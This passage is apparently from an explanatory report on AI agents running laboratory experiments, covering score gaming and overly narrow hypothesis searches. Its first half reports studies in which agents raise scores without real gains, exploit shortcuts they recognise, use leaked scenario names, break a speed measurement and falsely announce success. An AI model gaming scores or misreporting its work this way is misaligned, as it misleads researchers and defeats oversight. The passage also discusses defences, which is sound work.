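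Repeating the same test may help little, as a search for coronavirus drugs shows. In *Identifying SARS-CoV-2 antiviral compounds by screening for small molecule inhibitors*, 27 of 33 promising compounds still blocked a viral enzyme when researchers repeated the original test. The researchers then added detergent to break up clumps, replaced the DNA in the test with RNA, and used more ATP, which fuels the enzyme. Only five of the 27 worked about as well as before. Since the team changed three things at once, clumping may not explain all 22 failures. For instance, a compound that competes with ATP would also look weaker when more ATP is present.

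These researchers were choosing compounds from an existing collection. The problem could be worse with an agent that designs new ones, because it could keep making small changes that increase clumping and raise the score.

### How often do agents game an optics score?

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, measured this directly in simulated optics experiments. They gave language-model agents three kinds of task:

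- **Beam shaping:** choose a pattern that bends a laser beam into a desired shape.
- **Structured-light reconstruction:** project patterns onto an object and calculate its height from how they distort.
- **Interferometry:** work out the phase of light waves, meaning how far through its cycle each wave is, from the stripes they form when they overlap.

The study keeps three measurements separate. The visible score is a single number that the agent receives after each step. The diagnostic checks are several numbers, each measuring how far the experiment departs from one physical condition, such as keeping light inside the intended region. The reference measurement, which the agent never receives, compares the result with the true surface, phase or target pattern.

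Xu and colleagues count a gaming event when both of these are true:

change in score > score tolerance

change in reference ≤ reference tolerance

The tolerances allow for ordinary variation between repeated measurements. The researchers use the term "score increase without physical improvement", which is fairer than "gaming" because the definition doesn't require the agent to know what it is doing. The definition also covers fairly harmless steps that leave the reference unchanged.

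The experiment varied both the feedback and the instructions, and produced 7,486 valid decisions on 90 problems.

| Instruction to the agent | Gaming events with the score alone | Gaming events with the score and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid step | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Put the score first | 39.0% | 1.9% |

The difference between the columns held for all 25 combinations of tolerances the team tried. Asking for a higher score did much more damage when the agent had no checks.

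These are percentages of all decisions, so an agent could lower its rate by raising its score less often, but that doesn't seem to explain the result. On a separate set of 270 problems, agents with the checks reached the physical target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases, compared with 33.9% to 60.1% for four other strategies. One of the four gave the agent meaningless numbers in the same format as the checks, so extra numbers alone did not produce the same success rate.

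As in the example of the four dim spots, the beam-shaping score didn't fully count light that missed the intended region, so it could rise as more light missed. One of the checks measured this stray light. In structured-light reconstruction, the score could rise because the measurements seemed to cover more of the object, even if the extra points gave no valid height. Gaming events were rarer in interferometry, where a closer fit to the stripes usually meant a better reconstruction.

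A misleading score may be worse than no score. In the structured-light task, agents given only the score chose the most useful of six possible steps 2% of the time, compared with 17% for random choice. With the checks, they chose it 34% of the time. That comparison used only three groups of problems, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The checks also work better separately. In another comparison, the rate of gaming events was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% when the team added all the checks into one number, and 2.3% with separate checks. A total can improve even when one error gets much worse. For example, if stray light rises from 2 to 5 while another error falls from 6 to 1, the total improves from 8 to 6.

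### What the optics results leave open

The agents made all of these decisions in simulation. Xu and colleagues then ran some of the chosen procedures on three real instruments, but didn't return the results to the agents. This tested whether the procedures work on real equipment, not how often an agent would game a real instrument. Results were also somewhat better in simulation than on real equipment. In beam shaping, where the target width was 0.50 units, the spots were 0.59 units wide in simulation and 0.67 on the instrument.

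People designed the checks, and a new instrument would need new ones. Once the checks existed, the language model added little over a fixed rule that used them. The fixed rule needed 0.8% less of the total experimental budget on familiar problems, and the language model needed 2.5% less on unfamiliar ones. The team compared budgets, not gaming events, but the result suggests that much of the benefit came from the knowledge of optics that people had put into the checks. They only had to do so once, though, and nobody reviewed the agents' individual decisions.

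Even if each decision has only a 0.9% chance of being a gaming event, a campaign of 50 independent decisions has about a 36% chance of including at least one. A single event may do little harm, unless it produces the final recipe or later experiments build on it.

### Agents that recognised the shortcut

The optics study doesn't show whether the agents knew that their gains were empty. In Prasad, Anto and colleagues' *BaitBench* (2026), they often did.

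Seven agents wrote programs to predict values from data, and each data set contained a shortcut that improved the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one. In one task, the samples came in groups, and each group had its own offset that the measurements couldn't predict. The public test used the same groups as the training data, so a program could do well by looking up each group's average. The hidden test used new groups, which had no averages to look up. A laboratory could create the same shortcut by accident if samples made with one batch of reagent appeared in both the training and test data.

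AI judges found that agents gamed the score in 57.1% of runs. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which barely attempted the task in many runs, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gaming was more common with 100 samples (70.7%) than with 100,000 (47.9%), which is a concern for laboratories, where data are often scarce.

Some of this behaviour was reasonable. In half of the runs, the instructions banned direct use of the test answers but otherwise just asked for the best score, and using a group's average is a sensible way to get it. In the other half, the instructions warned against such shortcuts, but the rate of gaming fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the gaming runs contained signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut or questioned its method. The agents submitted the solution anyway, like those in the earlier failure study that found a critical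 flaw in their work and didn't change the conclusion.

Software optimisation has a similar problem. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, reports that 73.8% of optimisations on one set of programming tasks and 46.8% on another raised a proxy score without any gain on the real task. Both these studies count whole runs or optimisations, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the optics figures for single decisions.

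*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contained an accidental shortcut. Agents tested small batches of simulated drones to learn which designs survive, then submitted a final design. The software's output included the name of the hidden scenario. One name contained the words "trap" and "env shift", and an agent inferred from it that conditions would change before the final test.

Across 13 models, agents repeated the hidden name in 20% to 62% of their trials. Survival in those trials was on average 18.5 percentage points higher than when the researchers removed the name. The score correctly reflected better drone designs, but it was misleading as evidence that the agents had learned from their experiments.

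A file in a real laboratory may well contain the identities of the controls or the results of the reference measurements. An agent could use these much as it would use a file of answers, although no file contains the answer to an open scientific question.

Chen and colleagues discovered the leak because some agents seemed suspiciously well informed in their reports. A high survival rate alone would have looked like success. The opposite error was easy to find by measurement. In 39 sessions, agents announced success with designs that clearly missed the target in the final test.

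### Has this happened on real laboratory equipment?

A brief search found no clear case of a language-model agent gaming its score on laboratory hardware, but such cases may exist, and a laboratory that never makes reference measurements would have trouble noticing one. GPT-5's protein recipes showed a gap between score and goal, since their yields in plates didn't predict their yields in tubes, but nothing suggests that the agent was exploiting this gap.

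In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 5 run a robot that mixes food colouring with water. The score measured how closely each mixture's light absorption at three wavelengths matched a target. Claude matched all three targets, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. A Bayesian optimiser matched two, after 21 and 34. For the last target, Claude concluded that the remaining error was only measurement noise, then ran simulations to find a way to improve the score slightly. This failed, and any further gain would mostly have been luck.

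Qin and colleagues point out that two mixtures can match at three wavelengths and differ at others. This was fairly unlikely in their task. The agent could vary only three dyes, because water made up the rest of each mixture. Three readings are normally enough to determine three amounts if the dyes absorb differently enough. With a fourth dye, many different mixtures could get the same perfect score.

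An older automated system had a related problem at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Online Multi-Objective Particle Accelerator Optimization of the AWAKE Electron Beam Line* (2020) describes software that adjusted magnets to narrow an electron beam. The adjustments also moved the beam, driving it off the detector or close to the edge of its opening. This movement was a side effect and not a false improvement, but it had a similar cause, because the software initially controlled only the beam's size. The researchers added a second control loop to keep the beam on its path.

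An agent that can adjust the data analysis has an easier way to raise its score. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Ogawa, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol supervised software that estimates the optical quality of thin films from the light passing through them. For one film, slightly moving the edges of the region that the software analysed changed the estimate from 172.6 to 192.7 millielectronvolts, a difference of about 11%. An agent whose goal was to improve this number could choose the most favourable edges.

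Wakabayashi and Ogawa made it difficult for their agent to raise its score without improving the experiment. The agent analysed each film in a new session, without seeing results from the others. It could attempt at most three adjustments, within set limits, and had to record its reasons. It could also decline to report a value. The standard software had failed on 20 of 203 films. The agent recovered values for 16 of those and declined to report values for the other four.

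In nine of the 16 recoveries, the agent only relaxed the required quality of fit, which is a reason to keep the limits tight. The study doesn't establish whether the agent would notice a calculation that finished normally but gave a wrong answer. The agent accepted all 183 values that the standard software had produced.

### What the defences cost

Telling the agent not to game its score takes almost no effort, but it doesn't reliably stop the gaming. In BaitBench, the rate of gaming with the warning fell by 24 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but rose by 8 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

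**Withheld references.** Withholding the reference measurement is probably the strongest defence, because an agent can't deliberately aim at a measurement it never receives. It can also be expensive. For the real structured-light tests, Xu and colleagues scanned the object with a separate laser instrument that took a reading every 2.5 micrometres. Few laboratories would do that after every experiment, but they could do it for a random sample.

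As in human review, a random sample catches common problems much more easily than rare ones. The laboratory should also always check the winning recipe, because the search selected it for its high score. It should be careful about sending the agent back to try again whenever a recipe does poorly on the reference, since the agent learns a little about the reference from each rejection.

A second method of measurement has to check the quantity that the agent could distort. It may be as simple as adding detergent to a drug test, or it may require another instrument. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents tried to make a language model run faster without losing too much accuracy. GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a system with a reported speed of 118 million tokens (pieces of words) per second. The submission broke the speed measurement, but the system still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers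 when it needed 121.6. An independent clock would have been more useful than a stricter accuracy check.

Software can run **separate diagnostic checks** after every experiment, as it did in the optics study. Most of the effort comes at the start, when experts have to decide what could go wrong and confirm that each check detects it. The agent can see these checks, so they become targets too, and conditions the experts didn't think to include can still get worse.

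A laboratory can test its score before trusting it by running samples that should fail. *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity* assembles compounds known to mislead drug tests, including clotrimazole, an antifungal drug that blocked three unrelated enzymes by forming clumps. Chemists should be suspicious of a new test in which clotrimazole scores well.

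*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a software version of this idea. One set of test questions accidentally included a case that no honest agent could pass. Agents that had found answers in old files scored 100%, passing even that case. Without access to the files, agents scored 68.1%. Such tests require few resources, but nuisance compounds can only expose tricks that chemists already know about.

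*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) separates exploits that would work on almost any task, such as editing the grading program or deleting bad runs, from those that depend on one particular task. File permissions can block many of the general exploits, but a restricted agent may be unable to repair real faults. In the droplet campaign, the agent found the false 180° angles because it could examine how the program recorded failures. Read-only access to the records would preserve much of that ability. However, the drone game shows that reading can be enough for a shortcut, so the laboratory would have to keep reference results and the identities of controls where the agent cannot read them.

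Laboratories also need to retest their defences when they change agents. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle in the computer game NetHack. It learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations and then wait near other monsters until one looked like the Oracle, which the software recorded as a success. Earlier agents hadn't found this trick, but that was poor evidence that later ones wouldn't.

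Task-specific exploits are the hardest to catch automatically, because recognising one requires knowing what real progress looks like. People caught the evolved radio and the leaked scenario names, but human judgement can also be exploited. Dharna and colleagues describe a robotic claw that was trained to grasp objects using people's judgements of video clips. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues to help people judge depth. A sensor that measured whether the claw was carrying any weight would have exposed the trick without a human judge.

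## Can experiments correct a search that is too narrow?

Here is an invented case. A laboratory wants a higher yield from a reaction. The people who set it up chose catalyst A, so the software can change only the temperature, and it gets these results:

| Temperature | Yield with catalyst A |
|---|---|
| 60°C | 54% |
| 70°C | 60% |
| 80°C | 62% |
| 90°C | 60% |
| 100°C | 54% |

The replicates agree, the controls look normal, and a reference measurement confirms the 62%. The optimiser correctly identifies 80°C as the best temperature, and the campaign ends without anyone having tried catalyst B, which would give 90%.

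Every measurement is correct, but none reveals the loss, because the table would be the same if catalyst B gave a 9% yield. Better instruments or a cleverer analysis of these five yields wouldn't reveal it either, but a single experiment with catalyst B at a suitable temperature would. So an experiment can correct this mistake, but only if something prompts the laboratory to run one that its software can't propose.

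### Why more data can't rescue a missing hypothesis

The reason lies in Bayes' rule:

new probability = old probability × (chance of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ overall chance of the result)

If an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of zero, updating on an experiment leaves it at zero, whatever the result. A very small probability can still rise. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis one chance in 1,000, and then gets five independent results that are each five times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The probability rises to about 76%.

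Programs usually exclude a hypothesis by leaving it off the list rather than by assigning it a probability of zero. The effect is the same, but the omission is harder to notice. The probabilities of the listed hypotheses still add up to 100%, so those hypotheses share the probability the missing one should have had.

An option can be missing for several reasons, and the remedies differ:

| What limits the search | Example | How to widen it |
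|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laboratory that measures only growth can't test a claim about the shape of cells | Connect another instrument |
| Permitted ingredients | Catalyst B wasn't on the list, and GPT-5 had to ask for new reagents in the protein study | Buy more ingredients |
| The database | The A-Lab took its targets from a database that contains only ordered crystals | Add another source of targets |
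| The model's habits | In the OPERA optics study, 52 of 53 generated strategies belonged to known families | Add proposals from people or other models |

A person can notice a gap in a stock list or a database by reading it, but there is no list of the ideas that a language model is unlikely to have. To find those gaps, the laboratory has to compare the model's proposals with someone else's.

### Adam and the missing kinases

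The robot scientist Adam, whose results appeared in 2009, got its hypotheses from a model of yeast metabolism. Biologists knew that yeast contains certain enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, but not which genes encode them. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how Adam looked for those genes:

1. It searched the model for a reaction whose enzyme had no known gene.
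2. It looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms.
3. It found yeast genes with similar sequences and proposed that one of them encodes the enzyme.
4. It used the model to predict which nutrients would affect the growth of yeast without that gene.
5. Its robots grew the altered yeast and normal yeast, with and without those nutrients, and its software compared the growth curves.

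Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about 13 enzymes. Biologists verified three of the conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature. Human scientists had overlooked the genes involved, partly because several have duplicates with overlapping jobs. So a systematic search can find a good deal even within a fixed frame, but people supplied that frame. According to the University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO*, two Cambridge biologists helped build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments.

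Adam got one gene wrong. It predicted that YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, and the results of its tests with 11 nutrients fitted that prediction. But YIL033C encodes part of a kinase that helps to regulate metabolism, which could also explain the results. Adam's model didn't represent control by kinases, so Adam couldn't consider this explanation. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene may do both jobs.

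To illustrate the effect of the omission with invented numbers, suppose the growth results are 80% likely if the gene encodes either enzyme and 5% likely if it encodes neither.

| Explanation | Kinase left out: before → after | Kinase included: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Glutaminase | 30% → 87% | 30% → 56% |
| Kinase | 0% → 0% | 20% → 38% |
| Neither | 70% → 13% | 50% → 6% |

More experiments of the same kind would raise the laboratory's confidence in the glutaminase only towards 60% in the wider version. In the narrow version, they would raise it towards 100%, even though the experiments can't justify that much confidence.

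Sparkes and colleagues argue that if a database contains a false statement, the robot will probably propose a false hypothesis, and the experiment will refute it. They accept that a robot has more trouble when its background knowledge is missing something, and they recommend larger models. A larger model would have included kinases. A current language model would probably know about this one, since biologists were already publishing on it in 1990, but any model will be missing some knowledge.

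They also answer the objection that robots eliminate lucky discoveries. They argue that such discoveries usually come from experiments whose designers hadn't considered all the possible outcomes, so richer models and better reasoning should help. This is only partly convincing, because software can detect a surprise only if the instruments measure it. Adam tracked growth by measuring how much light passed through each culture, so it would probably have missed a change in cell shape that didn't affect growth rate.

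Later systems have enlarged their own models. *Genesis* (2024), a paper from Ross King's group, describes one that added 92 genes and 1,048 interactions to a model of yeast. These additions widened the model, but they were of kinds it could already represent, whereas Adam's model had no way to represent a kinase's control of metabolism.

### A yeast laboratory with language models

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a new system from King's group. It joins automated reasoning and language models to Eve, the robot scientist that followed Adam. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, explain how it gets from databases to an experiment:

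1. The system starts with about 60,000 facts about yeast genes, chemicals and traits.
2. Reasoning software looks for patterns in these facts and writes 735 rules.
3. A statistical model links the rules to the amounts of amino acids in yeast cells, which gives 1,933 hypotheses. One of them links low arginine to poor resistance to lithium.
4. GPT-4o designs a test using the compounds in stock, and a person checks that it is safe.
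5. Robots grow the yeast for 20 hours, record its growth and measure the chemicals inside the cells.

The search for rules started from the 25 genes with the most recorded traits, so a pattern found only in neglected genes had little chance of becoming a rule.

The paper reports results for nine hypotheses, eight from the databases and one from an earlier result. Each predicted that a higher or lower level of some substance would make yeast better or worse at surviving a stress, such as caffeine or acid.

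| Effect on resistance to the stress | Number of hypotheses |
|---|---|
| In the predicted direction | 3 |
| In the opposite direction | 3 |
| No clear effect | 3 |

Of the six hypotheses tested that showed a clear effect, the effect went in the predicted direction for three, which is what guessing would achieve. Six is too few to judge the method. The database now also contains the failures, so later searches can use them. Only one hypothesis passed every check. Extra arginine made yeast more sensitive to caffeine, and the arginine accumulated inside the cells, as the hypothesis assumed.

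The experiments therefore corrected several false predictions. They also exposed the hypotheses' underlying assumption that the amount of a substance in the cell matters, rather than how fast the cell uses it. In three experiments, resistance changed even though the added amino acid did not clearly accumulate. Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that the cells had turned it into something else, and suggest measuring flows as well as amounts. Measuring amino acid levels alongside resistance showed that the assumption was too simple, but people had to propose the broader one.

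For each experiment, the software chose a control amino acid that its statistical model had not linked to the rule under test. The control still had a statistically significant effect in all seven of the main experiments. In one of them, the system was testing glutamate against formic acid, with alanine as the control. Yeast given both alanine and formic acid grew nearly six times as much as the separate effects of the two would predict, a much larger effect than glutamate's.

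The software had discarded hypotheses with no statistical link, so it would not have proposed alanine for that test, and the control was in effect an experiment outside the search space. One possible explanation for the seven results is that yeast responds to almost any amino acid when its food contains no others, as was the case here. None of the 1,933 hypotheses covered this possibility, because each concerned a single amino acid.

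To follow up the formic acid experiment, the system ranked the chemicals in the cells by how well they predicted growth, then tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one in stock. Aminoadipate partly protected the yeast, as predicted, although its level inside the cells fell instead of rising. Aminoadipate and formic acid are both highly toxic to yeast, so some of the apparent protection may only reflect that cells badly poisoned by one have little growth left for the other to reduce. The surprising result led to a new hypothesis, but it had the same form as the earlier one, and the choice of compound was limited to what was in stock.

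Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needs no intellectual input from people "beyond defining the framework's scope and limitations". This exception is large because the scope determined which explanations the system could consider. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), King says that people remain important for setting priorities, interpreting the wider context and developing research programmes.

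### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

A few yeast experiments can't show whether AI narrows research in general. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for this in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, of which about 311,000 used AI. Software turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together. The researchers then drew samples of papers and measured how much ground each sample covered:

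breadth = distance from the centre of the sample to its most distant paper

The median breadth was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often, which suggests that many people were following up on one popular result without building on each other's work.

The most likely reason is the availability of data, because AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of it, while popularity, earlier impact and funding priorities explained almost none of the pattern. Individual scientists also have a strong incentive to follow this pattern, since those who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations.

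The narrowing is small, and Hao and colleagues can't fully establish that AI caused it. Shared vocabulary about neural networks could also bring AI papers closer together on this measure. Most of the AI in the study was older software for finding patterns in existing data, so the result is weak evidence about laboratories that collect their own. Hao and colleagues recommend AI with more "experimental capacity", and cite Adam as an example. If researchers don't use AI on a topic because data is scarce, a robot that can produce the data may be part of the remedy.

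Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that scientists won't notice the narrowing. They describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but explore only those that AI tools can test. As an example from before the current AI boom, they note that when online studies became popular in social science, researchers relied more on what people said about themselves and less on observing their behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

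Closed-loop laboratories create the same temptation, since they work best on questions whose answers can be scored quickly with a number. A laboratory that tests thousands of recipes a week can easily look thorough. Messeri and Crockett describe this risk without measuring how often it occurs, but the catalyst example shows why good results within a narrow search wouldn't reveal that the search was too narrow.

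### People follow fashions too

Chemists don't seem to explore widely, so letting machines choose experiments would not clearly be a loss. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019) reports 548 crystal-growing experiments with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions. How popular a choice was among chemists did not correlate with whether the reaction worked. The random experiments also gave a better picture of the range of conditions in which crystals form.

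The researchers then trained models on both kinds of data. Models trained on the small random set outperformed those trained on a larger set of reactions chosen by people. *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist*, the researchers' own account, adds that models trained on human choices tended to inherit the human biases. These results weaken the case for leaving the search to chemists, but they also give a reason to distrust an agent that learned chemistry from what chemists published.

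People can program a robot to test unfashionable ideas that could hurt a scientist's career. About 880 of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes still have no known function, even though yeast is one of the most thoroughly studied organisms. In *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (2026), researchers used an automated laboratory to study one of them. That is only one gene, but a machine is better suited to working through a long list of neglected genes than a doctoral student who needs a publishable result.

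AI can also draw people towards neglected subjects. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in July 2021. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins without a previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early drug development has shown no such shift so far.

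This is compatible with the finding by Hao and colleagues, because researchers go where the data are, and AlphaFold provided data where there had been none. A closed-loop laboratory could do the same by measuring things nobody has measured, or it could add more data to a topic that already has plenty. Which it does depends mostly on who sets its targets. According to Scientific American, people still set the direction of inquiry at the A-Lab.

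### What could warn a laboratory?

A model's errors can reveal a factor that the search left out, but only if that factor varied during the campaign. Suppose replicates of a reaction scatter by 1 point, but the best temperature curve misses the measured yields by 4 points on average. Either the curve has the wrong shape or something other than temperature affects the yield. If the misses are larger with one bottle of solvent, that bottle is a possible cause the software can test. But if every run used catalyst A, the misses can't show whether a different catalyst would change the yield.

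An agent can allow for explanations it hasn't considered by reserving some probability for "none of these". Suppose it reserves 5%, then gets a result that had a 1 in 1,000 chance under every explanation on its list. Suppose also that if none of those explanations is true, it considers ten broad outcomes equally likely, and this result is one of them, with a 1 in 10 chance. The probability of "none of these" then rises from 5% to 84%. The agent still doesn't know the right explanation, but it has good reason to stop refining the ones on its list.

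This would be a sensible response to alanine's effect on yeast in formic acid. It wouldn't have helped Adam with YIL033C, where the results were unsurprising because they matched what a glutaminase would produce.

**A known maximum.** A yield can't exceed 100%, so 62% leaves plenty of room for improvement. The laboratory could analyse what else is in the flask. If it finds a lot of an unwanted product, catalyst A may be promoting the wrong reaction, which is a good reason to try another catalyst. In many searches, though, the maximum is unknown. For example, nobody knows the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct, so a laboratory can't tell how far its best material falls short.

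A laboratory could record every experiment that an agent proposes but that the laboratory lacks the equipment or ingredients to run. If 40 of the agent's 100 top-ranked experiments need a missing ingredient, the stock list is limiting the search. The Chalmers system gave GPT-4o the laboratory's constraints along with each hypothesis, so the model was unlikely to suggest anything outside them. Prompting it a second time without the constraints would take almost no extra work and would show what they excluded.

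None of these warnings would be certain to reveal catalyst B, so the laboratory should also set aside some experiments for options its software doesn't favour. If a supplier sells 19 other suitable catalysts, testing each one once takes 19 experiments and will find catalyst B if it works at the chosen temperature. If the laboratory also varies the solvent and the additives, it can't test every combination. But if one combination in 100 beats 62%, about 230 random trials have a 90% chance of finding one. A robot could run those trials in four hours at one a minute, or in nearly ten days at one an hour.

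Random trials work for catalysts because a supplier can list them, but there is no such list of explanations. Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "intelligence-limited" and not limited by the number of experiments. He said that most of the prizes in biology rewarded people who connected previously separate areas. He thinks brute force will produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough. Lila sells AI for scientific reasoning, so he has an interest in saying this, but the case of Adam and the kinase supports him. Adam could run up to 1,000 experiments a day but lacked one idea from another part of biology.
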